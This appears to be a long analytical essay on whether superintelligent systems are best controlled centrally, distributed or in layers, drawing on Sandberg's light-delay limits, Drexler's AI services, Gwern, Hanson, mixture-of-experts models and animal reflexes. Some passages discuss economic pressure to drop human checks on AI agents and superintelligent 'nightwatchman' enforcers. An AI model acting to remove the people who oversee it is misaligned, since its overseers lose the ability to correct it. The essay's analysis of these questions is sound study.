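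Local control works best when disturbances grow quickly and their effects stay nearby. When a one-metre pole hinged at the bottom starts to fall, its tilt grows by roughly half every tenth of a second. If a thousand robots each balance such a pole, they gain almost nothing from one another's measurements. A central controller that took half a second to respond would let each tilt grow about sevenfold before correcting it.

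Faster communication lets a central controller handle more of the work, but only up to a point, since light takes time to cross a large machine. Many systems also have both fast and slow problems to solve. A robot has to correct its balance within fractions of a second and choose a route over several minutes, which is why engineers often use layered designs.

A single AI could respond by running a copy of its model inside every robot. Each copy would act on fresh local readings, and all could serve the same objective, but the AI would no longer make all its decisions in one place.

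## How large a single mind can be before signals slow it down

A central controller has to wait for data from its sensors, and a very large one also has to wait for data from its own distant parts. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 30 cm in a billionth of a second. This delay hardly matters in a laptop. Some writers on superintelligence have imagined planet-sized computers called "Jupiter brains", and the delay affects whether a machine that large can work as one mind at all.

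### The delay ratio

Anders Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, compared the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time the system needs for one processing step. The ratio is

S = L/(vt),

where L is the length of the system, v is the speed of its signals and t is the time of one step. If S is below 1, a message from any part can reach any other within one step. If S is a million, each part completes a million steps while it waits for one message. By Sandberg's rough figures, the human brain has an S of about 1, since it is about 10 cm long, its signals travel at 100 metres a second and its nerve cells need about a millisecond per step. The processor chips of 1999 had an S of a hundredth or less.

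Sandberg's later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, turns this ratio into a limit on size. Light takes 2R/c seconds to cross a sphere of radius R, where c is the speed of light. For the ratio to stay at or below one, the radius can be at most about

R = tc/2.

If a part has to send a request and get a reply within the same step, the limit is half as large, or tc/4.

| Time of one step | Largest radius, one-way message | Largest radius, request and reply |
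|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 15 cm | 7.5 cm |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 750 km |
| 40 milliseconds | 6,000 km | 3,000 km |
| 1 day | 87 times the distance from Earth to the Sun | 43 times that distance |

A sphere with a radius of 1,500 km is slightly smaller than the Moon, and one of 6,000 km is slightly smaller than the Earth. These figures assume that signals travel at the speed of light. Optical fibres carry them at about 70% of that speed (Sandberg, 2018, *There is plenty of time at the bottom*), so a machine wired with fibre would need a radius about 30% smaller.

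The limit depends heavily on how often the mind's parts must coordinate. A processor may switch every nanosecond, but the parts of a mind don't all need to coordinate that often. If an AI took ten milliseconds to write each word, its parts could be 3,000 km apart and a signal could still travel between them once per word. Sandberg estimated that the human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, so a software mind running at human speed could extend about 30,000 km before delays slowed it down. If the same mind ran a million times faster, its limit would be about 30 metres.

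A ratio of one isn't a strict requirement either. The later post puts the brain's ratio somewhere between 0.1 and 10, and the web works with a far higher one. With a higher ratio, the parts have to do more work on their own between messages.

### A computer larger than the Earth

Sandberg sketched a planet-sized computer named Zeus to illustrate these limits. It is a nearly solid sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 km and about 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Its processing units, or nodes, are 0.3 mm wide and switch about every trillionth of a second, the time light takes to cross one.

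Connections take up most of Zeus. Each node is linked to about 100 others, 99 of them nearby and one far away. A long link is only a ten-thousandth of a millimetre wide, but its average length is about 12,000 km, so it fills about 120 cubic millimetres. Since two nodes share each link, there are 60 cubic millimetres of long connections per node, while the node itself fills only 0.027.

The connections therefore take up about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes, or more than 99.9% of the sphere. Sandberg put the nodes in a layer at the surface, about 1,350 metres deep, and ran the connections through the interior. If every node keeps the same number of links, doubling the radius takes eight times as much material but makes room for only four times as many nodes, because the links get longer.

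The exact share depends on Sandberg's assumption that 1% of links are long. A machine whose distant parts had to exchange more data would need even more wiring per node. One whose parts worked mostly alone would need less, so near-decomposability saves space as well as time.

A message between two distant nodes in Zeus takes about 0.04 seconds on average, long enough for each node to complete 40 billion steps. If each step lasted a second, the message would take nearly 1,300 years. A signal can cross all of Zeus in 0.06 seconds, so the machine could still act as a whole about as quickly as a person does. But it would be a single mind only at that speed, and its nodes would do nearly everything without new information from the other side.

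### Small and fast, or large and slow

Heat also makes it hard for a computer to be both large and fast. A sphere produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. If P is the heat produced per cubic metre and T is the highest temperature the material can stand, the largest radius is

R = 3σT⁴/P,

where σ is a physical constant that relates temperature to radiated heat. Sandberg's post applies this to a sphere that can run at 3,600 K, about the temperature at which ordinary matter melts. With 100 watts of heat per cubic centimetre, somewhat more than the post gives for processors of its time, the radius can be no more than 29 cm. With the heat output of a human brain, it can be about 2 km. Pipes and external radiators would allow larger machines, but they take up space and so lengthen the delays.

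A computer can be much larger if it runs more slowly. For one type of circuit in the post, running at 3% of full speed cuts the heat to a thousandth, which allows a radius of 470 km instead of 470 metres. Each part works more slowly, but the larger machine does about 30 million times as much computing in total. It is also less unified, because slower steps let each synchronised region grow to only about 30 times its former width while the whole machine becomes 1,000 times wider. The number of separate regions therefore rises by a factor of about 30,000.

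People argued about compact and spread-out designs on internet mailing lists in the 1990s. Leitl (1997), in *Re: Setting the controls for the sun*, thought the choice depended on the source of energy. A civilisation that relied on sunlight would need a cloud of computers in orbit around its star, but one with fusion power could build a compact Jupiter brain. Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, argued that an object the size of Jupiter couldn't use all of a star's power without melting. He proposed a "Matrioshka brain" instead, made of nested layers of computers around the star. The waste heat of each layer powers a slower layer further out.

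Sandberg's spread-out design, Uranos, orbits a star at the Earth's distance from the Sun. Erasing bits is the part of computing that unavoidably produces heat, and by his figures Uranos could erase about 30 trillion times as many bits per second as Zeus. But a message between distant parts of Uranos takes 11 minutes on average.

Bradbury accepted that a compact brain might be fastest for a limited set of problems, and concluded that the best design depends on the size of the problem. The best design also depends on whether the problem can be divided into parts. Suppose a calculation has a billion steps, and each needs the result of the one before. A small computer that takes a nanosecond per step finishes in one second. If every step instead needed data from the far side of Zeus, the calculation would take almost two years.

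Now suppose the task is to check 10²¹ possible drug designs, each of which can be checked independently. A small computer that checked a billion a second would need more than 30,000 years. A planet-sized machine with a trillion such computers would need one second, plus a fraction of a second to hand out the work and collect the answer.

A large mind can keep some of the speed of a small one if it has fast local parts. Sandberg pointed out that people react quickly although their brains as a whole are slow, because low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower systems step in when needed. He conjectured that a mind with more such levels could be much larger and still be unified at the top. This is layered control inside a single mind. Its drawback is that the lower levels make some decisions before the top level receives the data, so the top level can only guide those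 decisions.

The top level's slowness may not matter much when it directs physical work. Sandberg observes that the physical world is slow compared with a fast controller. If a robot arm takes a tenth of a second to move, a processor with nanosecond steps waits 100 million steps for the result. A mind the size of a planet could plan the arm's work for the day almost as well as a small one could. A local controller would handle the movements, where feedback delays matter more.

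### Questions that take years to answer

Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest stars, so sending a question to a colony there and getting an answer would take almost nine years. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across. By the tc/2 rule, a single mind that filled it would need about 100,000 years for each step.

Governments dealt with slow messages long before space travel. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* describes a time when orders travelled only as fast as a person could carry them. A ruler could send a governor to a distant province with general instructions, but the governor had to make the urgent decisions.

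In *Against the Empire*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2008) used delay as one of several arguments against expansion. He contrasted two models of an advanced civilisation. The "empire-state" spreads from star to star and uses the resources of a large volume of space. The "city-state" stays mostly within its home planetary system and tries to use what it has as efficiently as possible. He argued that expansion beyond some size makes a civilisation less efficient because of delay, limited bandwidth and noise.

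He didn't calculate that size, and even his city-state would be far too large for a fast mind. A civilisation that reached Neptune's orbit would be more than eight light-hours across, so it could complete about three steps a day that involved all its parts.

Most of his case doesn't concern signals. He thought that beings who no longer reproduced biologically would lose the drive to spread that living things had. Interstellar travel would remain expensive, and settlers might destroy the life they found on other planets. An empire's military forces would also make it easier for a dictator to take control. A star's nuclear fusion converts less than 1% of its mass into energy. An efficient civilisation could get far more energy from the gravity of the star's remains, so it could stay at home for a very long time.

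Ćirković also argued that a large empire should be visible even in another galaxy, and astronomers have found none. He acknowledged that this isn't conclusive, since advanced civilisations may be extremely rare or may not have had time to build empires. His argument from motives is also open to the objection that a single civilisation that wanted to expand could take over most of the unclaimed stars, even if nearly all the others stayed at home. He cited a suggestion that more efficient city-states might contain such a neighbour, but the same delays would slow them in noticing it and responding.

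### Policies agreed in advance

Distant parts of a civilisation could act together without waiting for messages if they had agreed on a policy beforehand. The Effective Altruism Forum post *far coordination* starts from the fact that a calculation gives the same result everywhere. If a colony ship carries copies of the decision-makers at home, with the same values and way of making decisions, each copy will choose what the original would have chosen with the same information. The colony and the home system can also keep simulations of each other's leaders and consult them instead of waiting years for a reply.

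Colonies that follow the same rule can still duplicate each other's work. Suppose two colonies ten light-years apart both discover an unclaimed star halfway between them, and both follow the rule "send a ship to any unclaimed star". Both send ships, and one is wasted. The policy has to settle such cases, for example by giving the star to the older colony. Writing a good policy for every case is the planning problem for separate agents that Bernstein and colleagues showed to be hard. Even with a good policy, a colony can't respond to an event until the news arrives.

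The copies may also become less alike as they have different experiences. The post suggests two remedies. The civilisation could freeze its leaders' values or write a fixed constitution, but then it couldn't learn from its mistakes. Or its parts could check for differences and correct them from time to time, perhaps every hundred years for a colony at the nearest stars, but this would limit how far the civilisation could spread.

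Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) applies a similar idea to law enforcement. If one galaxy attacked another, nearby galaxies might not learn of it for millions of years, too late to prevent the harm. Forethought therefore proposes that every probe carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a short list of rules in the star system where it settles. This "nightwatchman" would stop anyone from seizing other people's stars, from causing astronomical suffering, or from triggering a physical process that could destroy the universe. It would also ensure that every probe leaving the system carried a copy of it. The inhabitants would govern themselves in all other matters.

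Forethought recognises that identical nightwatchmen could all have the same fault. Suppose there are a million star systems and any design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. If all the systems use the same design, there is a 99% chance that none has the flaw and a 1% chance that all do. If each has its own independent design, about 10,000 will almost certainly be flawed. Varied designs are better if each failure stays local, because most systems survive, but a single design is much safer if one failure could destroy everyone. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the agreed rules.

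The speed of light limits how large an area a single decision-maker can control and how quickly it can do so, but distant decision-makers can still share an objective. If the nightwatchmen kept their original goals, they could enforce the same code throughout the galaxy, and Bostrom might count the result as a singleton. It would not have a single will, because each nightwatchman would have to act on events the others might not learn of for thousands of years.

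## Many specialised AI services against one general model

Signal delays are a serious problem for a planet-sized mind but a minor one for a computer in a single building. Its designers still have to choose between one general model for every job and a separate system for each. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the best-known case for separate systems. He argued that AI could become superhuman in every field without anyone building a single superintelligent agent.

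### Superintelligence as a set of services

Drexler calls his model comprehensive AI services. A service is a task that an AI system performs for someone, such as translating a book or designing a spacecraft. No single service needs every ability. A translation system, for example, doesn't need to be able to drive. But people keep wanting new services, so the set of services has to be able to grow. Drexler solves this by treating the building of AI systems as another service that AI systems can provide.

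Suppose a hospital wants software to schedule its operating theatres. One service finds out what the staff need, another designs and trains a scheduler, and others test it, monitor it in use and upgrade it. Each of these jobs has a clear end. The scheduler the hospital receives cannot redesign itself.

Drexler contrasts this with artificial general intelligence (AGI) built as one agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. That agent would need the same functions, including the ability to do AI research, but inside a single opaque system. He argues that this makes the job harder, because developers would have to find goals that lead the agent to do every useful task and nothing else. With separate services, engineers can test each part alone, reuse the parts that work, and have independent systems look for faults in a proposal.

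Part of this argument is true by definition. Drexler says "comprehensive" in his model means much the same as "general" in AGI, and he includes a service that coordinates all the others behind one interface. A user might not be able to tell such a system from one large AI. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether separate parts can do the work as efficiently as an integrated system.

Drexler thinks critics overestimate the drawbacks of specialised services because they imagine dividing a complete mind. He says developers usually start with separate components and join them, for example combining speech recognition with route planning to make a car that takes spoken directions. This was a fair description of AI engineering in 2019, but it doesn't show that joining components will still be the best method once developers can train a broadly capable system directly.

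### Learning in one place and acting in many

Drexler's proposal is more centralised than it may sound, because he wants AI systems to learn together even when they act separately. In his example, if N self-driving cars send their experience to one developer, the developer collects experience N times as fast as it would from a single car. The training cost per car also falls to 1/N, because every car can run the same software.

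Suppose a dangerous situation comes up once every 10 million km of driving. A car that covers 15,000 km a year would meet it about once every 670 years. A fleet of a million such cars would meet it about 1,500 times a year, and after the first few cases the developer could train all the cars to handle it. Cars that learned only from their own driving couldn't compete.

Drexler claims this advantage only for agents with similar tasks. If driving experience also helped a system write letters or diagnose illness, the same argument would be a reason to train one model for everything.

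### How much one model can learn

In 2019 Drexler doubted that learning would transfer widely between tasks. He accepted that end-to-end training, in which one network learns to turn raw input into a finished result without separately designed stages, had succeeded on bounded tasks. But researchers had found it hard to transfer skills even between similar computer games, and he thought it implausible that training a single undifferentiated system was the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving.

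Drexler gave the example of a child running after a ball. This is rare on roads but common in playgrounds, so a system trained only on driving might not learn to expect it. He concluded that a self-driving car should draw on a separate component with a broad understanding of people. The example is an equally good argument for training one model on both roads and playgrounds.

Large language models soon showed that learning could transfer much further than he had expected. Developers train a general model once, at great expense, and then fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on examples of a particular job. If the general model costs F, fine-tuning costs a per job, and training a separate model from scratch costs c per job, the general model is cheaper when the number of jobs is greater than

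F/(c − a).

Suppose F is $1 billion, a is $100,000 and c is $10 million. The general model is then cheaper for anyone with more than about 100 jobs. For 1,000 jobs it costs $1.1 billion, compared with $10 billion for separate models.

Drexler has since acknowledged that he had no idea how strong and general language models would become. His picture of many specialised services can still hold, because a developer can turn one general model into thousands of them. But those services all come from the same model, which few organisations can afford to train.

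### Sutton's bitter lesson

Two months after Drexler's report, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), argued in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), that general methods that make use of more computing have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. In 1997 a program relying on massive search defeated the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

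Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computing. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but it stops being enough as computers get faster, while search and learning keep improving. He adds that the world is too complex for researchers to write its structure into a machine by hand.

"The Bitter Lesson" is about general methods, although people often cite it in favour of one general model. The 1997 chess computer could only play chess, yet it illustrates Sutton's lesson. His argument counts against Drexler only where people decide in advance how to divide the work. If engineers split a task into perception, planning and action, they may prevent the system from finding a better division. Drexler's services could avoid this problem if AI systems divided the work themselves and tested many alternatives.

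### From tools to agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern raised a different objection to systems that only give advice. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that AIs which act for themselves will outcompete AIs that leave every action to a person. The economic part of the case relies on Amdahl's law. If people account for a fraction h of the time a process takes, and AI makes the rest of it s times faster, the whole process becomes

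1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster. When people take half the time, an AI that does its own share 100 times faster only speeds up the process by a factor of 1.98, and no AI can make it more than twice as fast. The better the AI gets, the more a company gains by removing the people.

Human help may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", players used chess programs as assistants. At first grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly chose between moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

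Gwern also offers a proof similar to the dominance argument for central control. An agent can always choose to only give advice, so it can do at least as well as any tool, as long as it has enough experience to learn when to hold back. Being able to act also helps an AI learn, because it can choose which data to collect. Similarly, a medical trial can reach an answer with fewer patients if it assigns more of them to the treatments whose effects are least certain, instead of dividing them equally.

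None of this requires a single AI. A system that trades only government bonds is both an agent and a specialist, and Drexler's services include agents with bounded jobs. But Gwern also argues that an AI can do more when it controls more of its surroundings, which does favour fewer, larger systems. For example, a navigation app can cause a jam by recommending the same side street to thousands of drivers. If it could also control the traffic lights, it could prevent some of those jams. This is a reason to keep merging services whose actions affect each other.

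Human checks are a more direct problem for Drexler. The blogger Peter McCluskey considered a project to cure cancer in which people approve each smaller goal before the AI systems start work on it. He thought this might delay a cure by hours or months compared with a single agent. Drexler answers that basic research needs few such checks because its results don't affect the world directly, and that human guidance is part of what makes an application useful. His answer is reasonable for research on algorithms, but less convincing for a company whose competitors have dropped the checks.

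### How large the natural units are

Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, reduced the disagreement to the question of how large "lumps" of tasks are. A lump is a group of tasks that separate systems would do much less efficiently than one system. Drexler's many services will win if most lumps are small, but will lose to a single system if one lump contains nearly every task.

Drexler's critics, whom Hanson quotes at length, expected large, general systems. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought that structured systems would come first because they need less computing power, but that one agent trained end to end would eventually beat them at most tasks. Another critic argued that many complex tasks don't divide neatly, and that if many services need similar abilities, it is more efficient to put those abilities in one system.

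Hanson replied that companies, as in Williamson's account, buy what they need unless they have a particular reason to make it themselves. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a few giant firms, but most scholars today don't think unregulated firms would grow that large. Hanson saw the same mistake in predictions of one huge AI without much internal structure, since people have also long overestimated how easy it is to build large unstructured software. He suggested that anyone who feared large AI providers should first address the rules that favour size, such as taxes on trade between firms but not within them.

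The critics have been closer to the truth about training. Nearly every job uses some understanding of language and of how people behave, so it is more efficient for a model to learn these once. That makes training one very large lump of work. Hanson's evidence applies better to the use of AI than to its development. A thousand companies can run the same model for their own purposes without coordinating any more than firms that use the same spreadsheet software.

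### What a training budget can buy

Drexler returned to the subject with a new argument from cost. Drexler (2025), in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, starts from the fact that the computing needed for training grows with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, multiplied by the amount of text it reads. The most efficient amount of text is itself roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Training a model with N parameters therefore costs about

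C = kN²,

where k is a constant. For the same money, a developer could train m smaller models with N/√m parameters each. Their combined size would be √m × N, so 100 small models would have ten times as many parameters in total as one large model.

The table starts from Drexler's example of a model with 500 billion parameters. The last column adds the common rule of thumb that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter.

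| Models for the same budget | Parameters in each | Parameters in total | Text read in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 billion | 500 billion | 10 trillion tokens |
| 100 | 50 billion | 5 trillion | 100 trillion tokens |
| 10,000 | 5 billion | 50 trillion | 1,000 trillion tokens |

A small model also uses less computation per answer. Drexler estimates smaller models could produce 10 to 100 times as much output per dollar.

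By the same rule, each of the 10,000 models would train on 100 billion tokens (last column), but a field such as cardiology probably has far less text. The cardiology model would have to train mostly on general text, as would the other 9,999, so they would all learn many of the same things. Their total number of parameters therefore overstates how much they have learned between them.

Strong small models also take more compute to train than expected from the formula. One of Drexler's examples is Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters that is respectable at coding and mathematics. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which is some 4,500 tokens per parameter for Qwen3-8B. If large and small models are trained on the same text, training compute rises only in proportion to size. The compute needed to train a model with 500 billion parameters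 is then enough for about 60 models with 8 billion, rather than the 3,900 given by the formula, and together the small models are no larger than the single large one. Alibaba also used its larger models to teach the smaller ones. Small models still save on each answer, but the extra capacity depends on assumptions that don't match how developers train good small models.

Drexler acknowledges that specialised models have other drawbacks. Somebody has to find the right data and judge the results, and experts in a field such as cardiology seldom know how to train a model. He expects AI assistants to supply the missing expertise.

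### Generality as a speciality

Drexler now sees a permanent role for large general models. He describes knowledge as a compact core of general principles surrounded by increasingly specialised fields. A general model would hold the core, work out what a job requires and direct the specialised services. Biomni, a biomedical research system from Stanford, gives a language model access to 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

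Drexler observes that a model specialised in coordination could direct enormous AI resources while having few capabilities itself. Such a system would spread skills across many specialists, but one model would direct them, so the system could still act as a single agent.

His *Framework for a Hypercapable World* suggests dividing up the job of direction too. Several AI systems would compete to propose plans, and others would criticise the plans. People would choose one, specialised systems would carry out its parts within fixed budgets, and monitors would report problems. Drexler compares this to a space programme, which can reach the Moon even though nobody understands the whole spacecraft. The comparison shows that such organisations can do difficult things, but not that they do them faster or at lower cost than a single capable system could, because no such system has been available to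 compete with them.

### The market for cheaper models

Companies often choose a cheaper model that is good enough over the best one. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that this will produce many specialised agents, and that general intelligence may first appear in a network of them, which they call "patchwork AGI". For example, one agent might receive a request for a financial report and have a second find company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse the trends. Together they could produce a report that none of them could have produced alone.

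The argument is partly economic and partly technical. The economic part is that a frontier model, one of the most capable available, costs too much for most tasks. Tomašev and colleagues expect that specialised models might still cost slightly less even if frontier models became much cheaper. But dividing up the work and checking the results also cost money, which may cancel out such a small saving. They recognise that the network will stay sparse if agents are expensive to deploy and connect. They do not measure any of these costs.

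The technical half of the argument, that individual models have uneven skills and can't complete long tasks, has become outdated faster than the other half. Tomašev and colleagues supported it by estimating that most models could only complete software tasks that would take a person less than three hours. By May 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had measured one model at 16 hours or more. A network of models may still do more than its best member, but each improvement in general models reduces the number of jobs that need a network.

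Quirke and colleagues propose a router that would choose between models using the user's preferences and scores from specialised "judges" for qualities such as accuracy, legality and bias. They also argue that specialised models are easier to repair, because a fix to a legal model can be tested on legal questions alone, while a change to a general model may damage an unrelated skill.

The saving from a router depends on how often it is right. Suppose a general model costs 10p per question, a specialised one costs 1p and the router costs 0.1p. If the router sends 80% of questions to the specialised model, the average cost is 2.9p. Now suppose that 5% of all questions go to the specialised model by mistake, and that each mistake costs £2 to put right. This adds 10p per question, bringing the average to 12.9p, which is more than the cost of using the general model every time. The router saves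 money only if it makes this mistake on fewer than about 3.6% of questions.

Quirke and colleagues also appeal to David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything, provided each concentrates on what it does relatively well. The theory applies because a country can't turn its neighbour's workers into its own. But the same computer chip can run either a general model or a specialised one, so an operator should give each task to whichever model does it well enough at the lowest cost. If one model is cheapest for everything, the operator has no reason to use any others.

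### Where specialised and general models have won

Specialised models clearly lead in work that involves something other than text. By Drexler's figures from mid-2025, the strongest models for vision and speech recognition had up to about 2 billion parameters, and those for controlling robots up to about 0.1 billion, compared with hundreds of billions or more in the strongest general models. A robot's controller has to respond within milliseconds, so a small model has an advantage there even if a large one has broader knowledge.

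Some small models also do well at specialised reasoning. Drexler cites ether0, a chemistry model with 24 billion parameters. Its developer, the research organisation FutureHouse, reported that it beat much larger general models at designing molecules. FutureHouse made it by taking a general language model from the French company Mistral and training it further on hundreds of thousands of chemistry problems. The result is therefore evidence both for specialised training and for starting with a general model.

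In mathematics, by contrast, a general model has done better than specialised ones. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. They solved four of the six problems, but people first had to translate the questions into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 a version of Gemini, the company's general model, solved five of that year's six problems within the contest's time limit, working from the ordinary wording. This version had extra training in mathematics, so the comparison isn't purely between a specialist and a generalist.

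Programming contests provide a cleaner test of Sutton's claim. OpenAI specially trained one of its models for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics and gave it a human-designed strategy for choosing which programs to submit. The model scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. A later general model, o3, scored about 396 on the same problems, enough for a gold medal, with the same limit on submissions and no such strategy. The result shows how quickly general progress can overtake a specialised design, but it doesn't measure how much the strategy helped, because o3 was also a stronger model.

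These results come from the developers themselves and cover only a few fields. They suggest that a specialised model keeps its lead longest when it has data that a general model lacks, or when speed and running costs matter more than breadth. Researchers are still debating the issue. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) ask whether even humans are truly general, and call AGI a flawed concept for describing the future of AI.

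### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models now use a design called mixture of experts, and both sides can claim it as support. A language model passes each token through a series of layers. In an ordinary model, every token uses all the parameters in every layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several alternative blocks, the "experts", and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. If x is the layer's input, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it, the layer's output is

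y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x),

where the sum covers only the chosen experts. In Mixtral 8x7B, a model that Mistral released in 2023, each such layer has eight experts and uses two of them per token. The model has about 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for any one token.

Quirke and colleagues cite research on this design as evidence that specialised experts beat generalist models at lower cost. The design does save computing, which shows that a model doesn't need to use all its parameters for every token. But Drexler points out that it reduces the computing needed for training only by a constant factor. If a model uses a quarter of its parameters for each token, training takes a quarter of the computing. By his formula, a model ten times as large still takes 100 times as much.

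The experts are also unlike the specialists in Drexler's services. A single training run adjusts the router and all the experts together to reduce one measure of error. Nobody assigns an expert to law or chemistry. When Mistral's researchers examined Mixtral, they found that text from biology and philosophy papers went to much the same experts, and that the choice of expert seemed to depend more on grammar than on subject. Neighbouring words in a sentence can go to different experts. Developers often add a term to the error measure to spread tokens evenly between experts, so that none of the hardware is idle.

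An engineer can't remove one of these experts and sell it as a service, because its input is a list of numbers that only the rest of the network produces. A user also can't save memory by loading only the experts for one subject. In these respects a mixture-of-experts model is a single model, with specialised parts that are trained together for one objective.

The boundary between many separate models and a single one may become harder to draw. Drexler expects separate models to stop exchanging text and instead pass their internal numbers directly to each other, much as the layers of one network do. Engineers could still replace one of those models without retraining the rest, as long as the new model used the same numerical code.

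## Layered control in animals, robots and large engineered systems

Layered control, which puts fast local controllers under slower ones, is a compromise between central and distributed control. Its supporters think it is better than either for any system that must be both quick and well informed. Animals, robots, computer networks and power grids all divide decisions this way, though not always for the same reason.

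*Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure*, which discusses the evolution of brains, reserves the term "layered control" for systems whose upper and lower levels constrain each other. A lower level can act before an order arrives, and its actions then limit what the upper level can do next. This differs somewhat from a chain of command, in which every unit directs the units below it.

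### Reflexes

When something suddenly pushes a person's arm, the muscles respond in stages. The earliest response begins 20 to 25 milliseconds after a muscle starts to stretch, and in its simplest form it involves only the spinal cord (Torell, Rohlén and Dimitriou, 2026, *Temporal shift in task factor influence across the stretch reflex*). Another reflex follows at about 50 milliseconds, and deliberate movement at about 100. *Primary motor cortex and fast feedback responses to mechanical perturbations* describes the fastest response as the crudest and the slowest as the most sophisticated.

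The later reflex uses more information than the spinal reflex. A push on the forearm can turn the shoulder as well as the elbow, so the right correction at one joint depends on what happened at the other. *Long-latency reflexes account for limb biomechanics through several supraspinal pathways* (Kurtzer, 2015) explains that the spinal reflex responds only to the stretch of the local muscle, while the later reflex, which also uses pathways through the brain, allows for the mechanics of the whole arm.

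Torell and colleagues examined how much a person's goal affects each stage. Two groups of 16 people held a robot handle and prepared to move it to a target. The robot then jerked the hand 3.5 cm towards the target or away from it. The earliest muscle response depended mainly on the direction of the jerk and on the load the arm was already resisting. Between 75 and 99 milliseconds after the jerk began, the response also depended on the target, and was stronger if the robot had pushed the hand away from it. In the shoulder muscles, even the earliest reflex varied somewhat with the task, which suggests that the brain can adjust a reflex before the arm is disturbed.

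### The octopus's arms

Octopuses leave far more to local circuits. Sivitilli, Smith and Gire (2022), in *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus*, estimate that an octopus has more than 500 million neurons, about 350 million of them in its arms. This is probably because the arms are so flexible. If a planner considered ten positions for every joint, a robot arm with seven joints would have 10 million possible poses, while an arm that could bend at 100 points would have 10¹⁰⁰. An octopus arm can bend anywhere along its length, and Sivitilli and colleagues think planning its whole shape centrally would take too much computing.

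The nerves between the arms and the brain are also too few for detailed central control. The suckers contain about 18 million sensory neurons, but only about 140,000 nerve fibres carry signals from the arms to the brain. About 32,000 fibres carry commands back to some 3 million motor neurons, or nearly 100 motor neurons per fibre.

The brain therefore seems to select an action, such as reaching, fetching or rejecting, while the arm controls the details of the movement. When an octopus reaches for something it can see, its brain sets the direction and a bend then travels along the arm. *Embodied Organization of Octopus vulgaris Morphology, Vision, and Locomotion* estimates that the brain has to control only three or four variables. An amputated arm makes the same movement if researchers stimulate its nerve cord electrically.

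Grasping needs even less direction. When one sucker touches food, its neighbours bend towards it, and those that make contact trigger their own neighbours to bend too. This wraps the arm around the food without any part of the nervous system calculating the food's shape. But Olson, Schulz and Ragsdale (2024), in *Neuronal segmentation in cephalopod arms*, found that the nerve cord is divided into segments and that several adjoining segments must work together to control the arm's muscles. A ring of nerves also lets the arms exchange signals that bypass the brain.

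The brain can overrule some of these local decisions. *Designing Brains for Pain* describes experiments in which amputated octopus arms accepted a sardine but rejected one soaked in bitter quinine. Live octopuses could no longer reject objects after researchers removed the upper part of the brain, but they could if the researchers left one region of it intact. One part of the brain evidently suppresses the rejection reflex and another permits it.

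One drawback of local control in the octopus is that some useful information never reaches the brain. Sivitilli and colleagues cite experiments in which octopuses failed to learn to tell objects apart by weight, although their arms must adjust to the weight of whatever they lift. Other octopuses did learn which way to send an arm through a simple maze, so the brain has at least some information about an arm's direction. A central controller with all the data could easily compare the weights, but it would need many more nerve fibres and a much larger brain to use what they carried.

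### Fast and crude, slow and accurate

*Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (Nakahira, Liu and colleagues, 2019) presents a mathematical theory of why nervous systems combine layers with different speeds. A nerve of a given thickness can contain a few thick, fast fibres or many thin ones, which are slower but together carry more information.

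The eyes are controlled by a fast system and a slower one. When the head moves, a reflex from the balance organs of the inner ear turns the eyes the other way within about 10 milliseconds. Its nerve has about 20,000 fairly thick fibres. Following a moving object by sight takes about 100 milliseconds and relies on the optic nerve, which has about a million thin fibres. If a person holds their head still and waves a hand in front of their face, the hand starts to blur at one or two cycles a second. If they shake their head instead, the hand stays sharp up to about 20 cycles a second. The slower system also corrects the faster one. When new glasses change how far images move across the eye, the brain detects this and adjusts the strength of the reflex.

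In Nakahira and colleagues' model, the worst error in a layer can be no smaller than

max(0, T) + 1/(2^R − 1),

measured as a multiple of the largest disturbance. R is the number of bits the layer's nerves carry per time step, and T is the layer's total delay minus any advance warning. More bits take longer to arrive, so R = λTₛ, where Tₛ is the delay in the nerves and λ depends on how much nerve tissue the body can afford.

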